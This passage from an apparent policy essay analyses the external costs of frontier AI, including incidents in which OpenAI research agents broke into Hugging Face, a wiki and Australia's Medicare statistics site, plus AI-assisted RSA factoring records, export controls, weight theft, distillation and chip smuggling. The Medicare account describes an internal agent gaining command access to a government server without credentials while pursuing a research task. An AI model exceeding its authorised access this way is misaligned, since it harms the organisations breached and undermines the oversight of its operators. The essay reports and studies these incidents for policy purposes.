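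Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the records needed to establish what happened, and may not look at them until something outside forces it to. Anthropic's review fits that description, since it began only after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said it hadn't publicised the wiki incident because it was similar to others it had already shared. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that outside researchers found cases OpenAI had not disclosed, including attacks on an American data site and the University of New Mexico. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that even the cases both companies had disclosed went further than they first said.

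The published totals are therefore minimums, and American law does little to make them more complete. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events.

### What the incidents cost OpenAI

OpenAI bore some of the cost itself. By early August it had spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) suggests about $7 million as a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken that computing power from its research budget instead of buying more, which would have delayed its research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI said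 that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, so their full cost shouldn't be attributed to it.

The victims' costs are harder to establish. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the rebuilding, the outside investigators or the staff who worked around the clock. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a public record of everything the agents did. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that by late July OpenAI had publicly committed to neither and Delangue had not sued. Delangue wanted the computing power to build cyber defences across the Hugging Face community, so the $100 million is not an estimate of the damage.

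OpenAI may well have lost more from this incident than Hugging Face did. If the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million, OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost more than that, before counting the pause and the damage to its reputation. Its internalised share would be above one, although the victim might have received no compensation, because incentives depend on what the company loses, whoever receives the money. But OpenAI lost so much because Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public, and a developer loses nothing when its agents damage a small wiki and nobody traces it.

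People disagree about how easily OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Delangue calls it the first autonomous agent cyberattack, which suggests a new kind of problem, while some security researchers blame a badly configured test. But Delangue also told Forlini that constantly monitoring agents' logs "sounds like 101". Anthropic similarly writes that better checks of internet access and live monitoring could have prevented its own incidents or made them less likely. If so, at least some of the missing safeguards were fairly ordinary.

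### Encryption that everybody shares

A weakness in an encryption scheme affects more people than a flaw in a single product, because it affects every product that relies on the scheme. RSA, one of the most widely used schemes, depends on a number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number into those primes can read the messages it protects or forge signatures.

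From 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. In September 2026, that record was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

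Most modern systems use keys of at least 2048 bits, which are far harder to break. The work needed to factor a number N with the number field sieve, long the fastest published method for numbers this large, grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this estimate, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and factoring a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. The records therefore show a risk mainly to old equipment that still uses short keys. They also provide little evidence about uplift, because good programmers with the same machines might have done the same work more slowly.

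A better method would be much more serious, because the formula would no longer apply. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses that they found with AI. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises an early December report in The New York Times that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to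 the public, but outsiders can't judge that without the details, which the companies have good reason to keep secret.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If a foreign intelligence agency could find the same weakness next year, it is better to learn of it now. The case for a pause is stronger if the rest of the world is years away from finding it.

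If a widely used encryption scheme failed, everyone who relied on it would have to pay to replace it. Two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same scheme, so a bank can't finish switching until its customers and suppliers have switched too. Some electricity meters and industrial controllers have encryption built into hardware that lasts for decades, and their owners may have to replace the equipment. Replacing the scheme everywhere still wouldn't protect messages that someone had already recorded and could decrypt later.

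The planned move to quantum-resistant encryption gives an idea of the scale of these costs. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that it would cost the US government about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. Companies, hospitals and other governments would have their own costs. If AI forced organisations to make a change they already had to make, but sooner, it would be responsible for only part of the cost. At 5 percent interest, spending $7.1 billion three years early costs about $1.1 billion extra, plus the cost of any mistakes made by rushing.

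### The load on the grid

Data centres can also strain critical infrastructure simply by using electricity. A data centre that makes the grid less stable harms everyone connected to it, whatever its effect on prices.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated a sudden drop in data centre demand in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). In July 2024, a faulty transmission line in the eastern United States caused several brief voltage dips. Nearby data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Power stations were then generating more electricity than customers were using, so voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the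 voltage down.

The incident did not cause a blackout, but the way each data centre protected itself made the grid harder to run for everyone else, and grid operators had not planned for so many to do this at once. A larger group of data centres could cause a worse disturbance. NERC's account doesn't show how much of the data centres' work was AI.

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, and it attributes most of the increase to new data centres. The forecast includes projects that may never open. If they open before new power stations are ready, other customers will face a higher risk of shortages. Unlike most cyber harms, this risk can be traced to its source, because meters record every data centre's electricity use.

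### The losses nobody can trace

Nobody has a reliable total for the damage attackers have done with the help of frontier models. Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of an intruder's actions but couldn't tell which model was behind them until OpenAI came forward. Insurers have projected what a large attack might cost, but their projections don't show how often AI has been involved in attacks.

Even a perfect record of attacks would not show how many a new model caused, because attackers also improve their other tools. Suppose hospitals suffer 100 serious attacks in one year and 130 in the next, after a model is released. If the other tools alone would have produced 120 attacks, the model accounts for 10 of the 30 additional ones. At $10 million per attack, it accounts for $100 million of the $300 million increase in costs.

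The alternatives available to attackers are also improving quickly. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and this July it measured a smaller gap. If a closed model let attackers do an extra $600 million of damage a year and an open-weight model would match it after four months, the closed model's release would be responsible for about $200 million of damage. The figure would be higher if the open-weight developers had needed to learn from the closed model.

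## Costs to relations between states

When an AI model does damage abroad, the government of the developer's home country can bear some of the consequences. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into another country's tax office. Voters there expect their government to act, but its police and courts may have little power over a company whose staff, servers and money are in the United States, so it complains to the US government. American officials may then have to make amends with a concession in another negotiation between the two countries, and the developer does not bear that loss.

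The loss can be large even though it never appears in a budget. Suppose the US government has a 40 percent chance of persuading the other country to drop a levy that would cost American companies $500 million, and the break-in cuts that chance to 30 percent. The break-in has then raised those companies' expected costs by $50 million. The developer will count only the part of the levy that it would pay itself.

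A rival government might react more dangerously than an ally, because it may not believe that the break-in was an accident. When Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a breach by an OpenAI agent, a journalist asked whether a state was behind it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). An ally can usually accept the company's explanation, but if China found an American AI agent in one of its ministries, it might well suspect American intelligence and retaliate.

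### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The Australian case began in June 2026, when OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

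OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Albanese's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, and at least 29 more passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. Quicker reporting would have helped, but quicker detection could have saved more time.

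Albanese made the breach public on 24 September while in New York for the United Nations. He had already called Sam Altman to express Australia's "extreme concern", and he complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He set up a taskforce and asked for advice on whether to involve the federal police. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whose university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking" (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). By then, OpenAI's agents were known to have breached at least four Australian government websites.

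After the Australian government website hack, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered to Australian lawmakers in person (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

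Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the plans for new rules that the government announced on 10 November. A dedicated regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor". It is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

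The recommendations came from the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticises the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks did not suit this kind of incident. It argues that markets reward companies for building more capable systems quickly, so the law should make safety equally rewarding, which is close to the economic argument for regulation.

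### Who paid for the breach

The Australian case departs from the simple mechanism. In his opening statement, Albanese described a call to Altman but did not mention approaching Washington. Australia could go straight to OpenAI because the company and its Australian partner, NextDC, still needed the state government's approval for a 612-megawatt data centre they were planning in Sydney. A poorer country with few customers and no data centres to approve might have been able to turn only to the American government.

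The breach may still harm the United States indirectly. Washington was already objecting to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and to its levies on platforms that carry news. *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines* (Stan, 2026) describes a further warning about draft rules on social media feeds. Policy experts told The Straits Times that the breach would put more pressure on the relationship. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law, thought Australia's leaders either didn't expect an American backlash or had decided that public concern about AI made the risk worth taking. If so, the breach weakened Washington's bargaining position in any dispute over AI rules.

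The evidence that the breach harmed the alliance itself is weak. Stan's article appeared on 9 September, two weeks before the public knew about the breach, which means much of the friction had other causes. The News International's *Australia dismisses diplomatic friction with US following White House pushback* (2026) reports that Australian officials described ties with America as robust at the time. A month after Albanese's announcement, the two countries agreed with India and Japan to invest more than $85 million in AI around the Indo-Pacific.

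It is easier to argue that OpenAI's competitors bore some of the cost. Anthropic had no part in the Medicare breach, but it has a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt data centre in Queensland that also needs government approval. The planned regulator would cover every frontier developer operating in Australia. Australia was preparing AI laws before it learned of the breach, so OpenAI is responsible only for whatever the breach added to them. Stricter rules could also leave everyone better off if they prevented a worse breach.

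### What international law requires of the home state

If Australia had complained to the US government, it could have cited a principle from a dispute in which the United States was the victim. In the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, began damaging farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to the start of 1932, and an arbitration tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It also limited the smelter's emissions, so the company had to change how it operated.

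A state isn't normally responsible for what a private company does unless it directs or controls the company. It can, however, be responsible for failing to supervise the company, under a duty lawyers call due diligence. The duty requires reasonable effort, so a state that takes suitable precautions has met it even if harm still occurs. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling on pulp mills beside the river between Argentina and Uruguay, held that a state must adopt rules and enforce them with some vigilance.

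The UN's International Law Commission set out what the duty involves in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under the articles, a government must make companies get its authorisation before they do anything that risks significant harm abroad. It must base that decision on a risk assessment, notify and consult the countries likely to be harmed, and warn them without delay in an emergency. The articles cover a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of lesser harm, which would suit frontier AI. America's voluntary vetting of models before release would fall well short of these requirements, especially for an internal model like the one that breached the Medicare site.

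But the articles may not apply to AI. States have never made them a treaty, although parts reflect customary law, which binds states without one. They also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The harm might qualify if an agent shut down a power station, but it's hard to see how copying files from a statistics website would. The harm must also be significant, and Albanese himself called the direct implications minor.

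Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but they made this a voluntary norm. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law in cyberspace, treats the duty as binding. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough in practice to establish such a rule. Even a binding duty would have helped Australia little, because it depends on what the home government knew, and OpenAI itself didn't find the breach until August. Washington would find it harder to claim ignorance after a second such incident.

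States have a reason to leave the question open. If one state breaks a binding duty, the injured state may respond with proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal. Accepting the duty would therefore expose the United States to retaliation over its companies' mistakes. Australia would struggle to get a ruling, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

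### When Washington cut off its allies

A government's attempts to control the risk can also damage its relations with other states. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic then shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

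Kim (2026) reports in *Mythos Export Controls?* that allies saw an urgent need for their own technology once it was clear that Washington could cut them off whenever it chose. The European Commission began assessing the measure's effect on European users. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news service.

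Some of the foreigners with the most to lose from the export ban were trying to improve security. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that before the ban, Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use the earlier Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities. An ally that relies on an American model to find flaws in its hospitals' software has to consider that Washington could withdraw access without notice.

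Responsibility for the diplomatic damage depends on whether the order was justified. According to the German broadcaster DW, the US government was worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that rival models shared it. If the danger was serious and Anthropic could have removed it by delaying the release a few weeks, part of the damage to America's alliances was an externality of the release. If Anthropic was right, the government caused the damage.

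### Sovereign AI

The order strengthened demand for sovereign AI, meaning AI under a state's own control. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that in Europe the demand came from politicians who agree on little else, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders.

States can aim for different degrees of control over the AI they use. The cheapest option is to rent an American model but keep the data at home, but that would not have helped in June. A state that downloads an open-weight model and runs it in its own data centres can keep using it whatever Washington does. Training a model at home gives the most control, but few countries have enough computing power. *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney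 think tank, puts the share of AI capacity outside the United States and China at 12 percent.

A government that pays for its own AI is in effect buying insurance. Suppose a country's banks and hospitals would lose $20 billion if they went without American models for a year. If the government puts the yearly chance of that at 1 percent, a substitute that prevented the whole loss would be worth $200 million a year. If an order like the one in June raises its estimate to 5 percent, the substitute would be worth $1 billion a year. A national system costing $600 million a year would therefore be worth buying only after the order.

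Lifting the restrictions may not bring the estimate back down. By 30 June, less than three weeks after the order, the Commerce Department had authorised release to "specific trusted partners". But a foreign government now knows how quickly it could lose access, and once it has built a data centre it has less reason to rely on that access again.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is awkward for the United States. A country that downloads one to protect itself from American export controls may come to rely on Chinese companies for the next version.

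Sovereignty also means having a say in how companies build and use AI, which a country can lack even if it has reliable access. The Lowy Institute reports that in November the Philippines refused, for now, to sign a deal for new data centres that would operate under American law. The next day, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Under such a tax, countries might still get the models, but they would lose jobs, investment and a way to influence the companies.

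### Access as a bargaining chip

Control of the best models also gives the United States something to bargain with. It can offer friendly governments access, ask for cooperation on China or trade in return, and threaten to withdraw the offer. A slower American industry would have less to offer. This bargaining power is part of the positive externality of a national lead, so it belongs in the same calculation as the diplomatic costs.

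The ability to cut off access to American models gives Washington some bargaining power, but it is limited. A country that is cut off loses at most the American model's lead over the best alternative. Going by the measured gaps, that is a few months of progress in general ability and perhaps half a year in cybersecurity. The loss could matter a great deal to a government under attack, but it gives most others little reason to make a major concession. The threat also works best if Washington rarely carries it out, because every cut-off gives customers another reason to look for a substitute.

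Other countries also have bargaining power, because they control land, electricity, planning permission and access to their markets. The Lowy Institute argues that companies that could ignore one country's demands would find it much harder to ignore a bloc's. Australia's review recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research and safety work in the country, explicitly to gain leverage over them. Trump's proposed tax could leave countries like Australia with less to bargain over, but it would also give them less reason to side with American companies.

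None of this excuses the Medicare breach. America's bargaining power comes from having good models, and an agent that breaks into an ally's website does not add to it. The argument counts against a safeguard only if the safeguard would have reduced America's lead, and better monitoring of agents might not have reduced it much.

### How to measure the damage

Speeches about sovereignty are weak evidence of lasting damage, because politicians give up nothing by making them. Government contracts would be better evidence. If allied governments moved spending from American models to domestic or Chinese ones after June 2026, and those that had relied most on Anthropic moved the most, the cut-off probably did lasting damage. Researchers would have to exclude projects that governments had already planned and count what America gained, such as concessions allies made in return for access.

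The effects of the Medicare breach should be easier to isolate. Australia's AI laws are due in 2027, and researchers could compare them with what the government was planning before September. They could also check whether the United States objects to the new provisions as strongly as it objected to the social media rules, and whether it offers concessions to change them. If it raises no objection and the alliance continues as before, the breach will have done very little diplomatic harm to the United States, and OpenAI, its competitors and Australian taxpayers will have borne most of the costs.

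## Costs to economic security

A country's economic security can weaken without an attack. A foreign rival may copy the country's best AI models or buy the chips to build its own. The country's government and businesses may also come to depend on a few companies whose failure would seriously harm them. Private decisions contribute to all of these problems, but some of the losses are not externalities, because they fall on the people making the decisions or are only changes in prices.

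### Stolen models

A developer's most valuable secret is its models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power could use to run the models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) estimated that a frontier training run costs close to $1 billion, so a foreign government might much prefer stealing a model to building one. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, as users can with an open-weight model.

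The developer may lose fairly little, because it keeps the model and most of its customers, and the model will be out of date within months anyway. The rest of the harm, including the loss of part of the country's lead, is an externality.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), rates a developer's security on five levels, according to which attackers it could probably stop.

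| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic criminals |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best state hackers |

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with recent security reviews (recounted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). In early 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3. If both assessments are right, protection has improved only a little while the models have become much more dangerous.

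Known break-ins are consistent with this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used a Claude model to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Neither account reports stolen weights, which may be better protected than a company's other systems. But a government could put far more people and money into an attack than Hacktron could.

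Better protection is expensive and slows research. AI Frontiers points out that completely isolated networks could delay a company's work and put off talented staff who are used to an open culture. In his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that level 5 security would cost about a third of a company's budget, and cited a RAND estimate that the necessary research might take five years. He thought, correctly so far, that companies had enough incentive to reach level 3, and perhaps level 4 in some cases, but not level 5.

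Suppose a company with a yearly budget of $30 billion could cut its yearly chance of a theft from 30 to 10 percent by spending a third of that budget, $10 billion, on protection. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion and the rest of the country $70 billion, the protection would save the country, including the company, an average of $16 billion a year, well above its cost. The company's own share of that saving would be only $2 billion, so it would keep weaker protection.

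A cheaper option is to give extra protection only to the most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with those that developers use internally, which include versions without safeguards and versions trained, for testing, to be as dangerous as possible. If guarding these models reduced risk by the same amount for $1.5 billion, the company in the example would have reason to pay for it without government pressure.

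Money and good incentives might not be enough to prevent theft. Ladish recalls that China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter even though the US government badly wanted to protect them. Many companies worked on the project, and the attackers got in through some of the less secure ones. A later RAND report finds that the ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights because the ideas are spread more widely. For instance, an employee can remember a training method but not a trillion parameters.

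### Models copied through their answers

A rival can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

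Even level 5 security wouldn't stop distillation, because the copier uses the model as a customer does and may even pay for the answers. A developer has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its product, but it loses revenue whenever it blocks an honest customer by mistake. Blocking copiers may also achieve little if only one developer does it, because copiers that Anthropic shuts out of Claude can put more questions to GPT or Gemini. Each developer therefore has less reason to block them than it would if the others did too.

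The agencies' warning is evidence that Chinese companies copied American models, but it doesn't establish how much they gained. The companies still needed their own computing power and engineers. A better test would be whether their progress slows after American developers block them.

Copying also benefits users, who get cheaper models, and economists usually welcome the spread of knowledge beyond the company that paid for it. Copying harms security when it gives a hostile state or its hackers an ability they would otherwise have lacked. A copied chatbot that writes better advertisements, for example, would hardly threaten the developer's country, though it would hurt the developer.

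### A tax on chips that armies can use

Selling AI chips to China can create the kind of security externality that Gowa and Mansfield described in trade with adversaries. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) works out how heavily a government should tax such dual-use exports.

In the simplest version of their model, two countries trade with each other, and each country's security depends on the ratio of its military strength to the other's. Making the rival's military supplies 1 percent more expensive is therefore worth as much to a government as making its own 1 percent cheaper. A tax on chip exports raises the rival's costs, but it also raises the price of any electronics that contain the chips and come back as imports. If there are no other trade taxes, the best tax rate t is roughly given by

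t / (1 + t) = (1 + m × f − h) / e.

The military share, f, is the fraction of chip sales that reaches the rival's armed forces, including chips inside other products. The fraction that returns home in finished goods is h. The home country's military spending divided by the rival's is m. Finally, e is the percentage fall in the rival's chip purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, so it is high if the rival can easily find substitutes.

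Alekseev and Lin consider a case where 20 cents of each dollar of chips sold to China goes to the military and 10 cents comes back to the United States. If America's military spending is three times China's and e is 4, the best tax is 60 percent. The tax would still be 29 percent if the chips had no military use, because a country that sells something scarce can profit by charging foreigners more, as a monopolist would. The other 31 percentage points correct the externality. If China could find substitutes more easily and e were 8, the best tax would be 23 percent, of which about 10 points would correct the externality.

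In December 2025 President Trump announced plans to let Nvidia sell one such chip, the H200, then its second-most advanced AI chip, to China with a 25 percent export tax, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*. With the same military figures, the formula gives 25 percent if e is 7.5, but it also gives 25 percent with no military use if e is 4.5. The tax could therefore be a charge for harm to security or simply a way for the government to share in the profit.

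I think the formula understates the danger from AI chips. It treats military use as a share of sales, which makes sense for steel, because steel used in a warship can't also be used in a bridge. But an army that buys 2 percent of a Chinese developer's services gets a model as good as the one other customers get.

Trade policy also has limits. Alekseev and Lin apply a fuller version of the model to a possible conflict between the United States and China. In their model, reshipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy, while American export policy becomes much more powerful if allies adopt it too. Because most defence production is domestic, supporting it at home has about five times as much effect as trade policy.

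Selling chips can also benefit the seller's country. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that America benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. CNAS partly agrees. It favours restricting China's access to frontier AI while encouraging other countries to buy American, since Washington gains some influence over how customers use AI when they depend on American chips. A sale to an ally may therefore deserve a subsidy, although the ally could resell the chips.

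### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't pay export taxes, and a higher tax makes smuggling more profitable. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had previously said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a letter published by the committee.

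American prosecutors had already brought several cases. Quartz (2026) reports that one involves alleged exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips, and another involves $510 million in diverted products. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that in March prosecutors charged three men with smuggling. All three were tied to Super Micro Computer, which builds computers with Nvidia chips, and one was a co-founder. These are allegations, and prosecutors may find only a small share of all cases.

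Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. The company has developed technology to detect smuggling, created the post of chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls. He also said no company could stop smuggling by itself.

Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, whose products may pass through several more companies before reaching a user. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang blamed the smuggling on "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a technology company in Singapore, and got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to see all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed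 on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating.

The smuggling can be an externality even if Nvidia didn't know about it. Nvidia earns the same profit on a chip wherever the chip ends up, so without a legal penalty it has little reason to pay for inspections. If an order would bring $300 million in profit and has a 20 percent chance of reaching China, a company that cares only about money will refuse the order only if it expects a diversion to cost it more than $1.5 billion. When chips are scarce, a smaller cost may be enough to deter the company, because it can sell the chips to another buyer for nearly the same price.

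In June, Huang also argued that data centres built with smuggled chips would fail because their owners couldn't get Nvidia's support or repairs, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). The lack of support probably makes smuggled chips less useful, but people keep risking smuggling them, which suggests that buyers still find them worth having.

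Chinese developers can also get computing power without importing chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that these developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A tax on exports to China would not apply, because the chips are not shipped there. Detecting this use would require the data centre's owner to know who its customers are and what they are doing.

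### Suppliers too important to fail

Dependence on a domestic company can also be a security problem. CNAS finds that a few companies already hold much of the market for AI chips, data centres and models, and that circular financing may concentrate it further. For example, a chipmaker might invest in a developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Each company looks stronger while business is good, but if one fails, it could bring down the other. CNAS warns that if one company becomes too big to fail, the government may lose the power to protect national security against that company's wishes.

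Anthropic's spending plans show how large these commitments are. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that a filing on 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. But the company's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and the payments aren't all due at once.

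If Anthropic couldn't pay what it owed, its suppliers and lenders would lose money. They agreed to the contracts and could have charged more for the risk, so the loss becomes an externality only if they expect taxpayers to rescue the company. A lender with a 10 percent chance of losing $20 billion should charge $2 billion for the risk. If it expects the government to repay 60 percent of any loss, it can charge $800 million, and taxpayers bear the other $1.2 billion of expected loss. The developer can then borrow and build more than it would if it paid for the full risk.

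A rescue would cost taxpayers money, but the security concern is that officials might excuse unsafe conduct because they fear the economic damage from punishing it. Nvidia's case provides some evidence for this. Huang lost his position as chief executive in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he doesn't believe she is a spy. President Trump backed his return and has acknowledged that a falling stock market was part of the reason, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia's board said his return posed no security risk. The investigations have continued, so the company's importance hasn't put it beyond the government's reach.

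The American government also acted firmly against a leading developer when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Customers can often switch to a rival's model, and if a developer went bankrupt, somebody else could buy its data centres and weights.

Concentration could make AI safer. Unlike the three labs in Gan's model, a single lab would have no domestic rival to race and would take into account the whole hazard to the industry. CNAS notes that a more decentralised market might make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on good safety practices.

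The security risk is therefore better measured by how long the armed forces, hospitals and power companies would need to replace a supplier that failed or refused to cooperate than by the supplier's size. The government could let even a very large developer go bankrupt if they could switch in a week, but a much smaller company could have a great deal of power over the government if switching took a year.

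### The memory-chip shortage

Data centres' demand for memory chips has raised phone prices, which mostly moves money from buyers to sellers. This demand could also leave some buyers without chips, because supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to an IDC estimate that Gangwar reports.

A supply interruption is more serious if the buyer makes something essential. Suppose a manufacturer of patient monitors could guarantee its supply with a long-term contract that costs an extra $2 million a year. Without the contract, it has a 5 percent chance each year of having to stop production, which would cost the manufacturer $20 million and hospitals and their patients another $100 million. The contract's expected savings are $1 million a year for the manufacturer and $6 million for everyone together, so the manufacturer won't sign, even though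 society would benefit.

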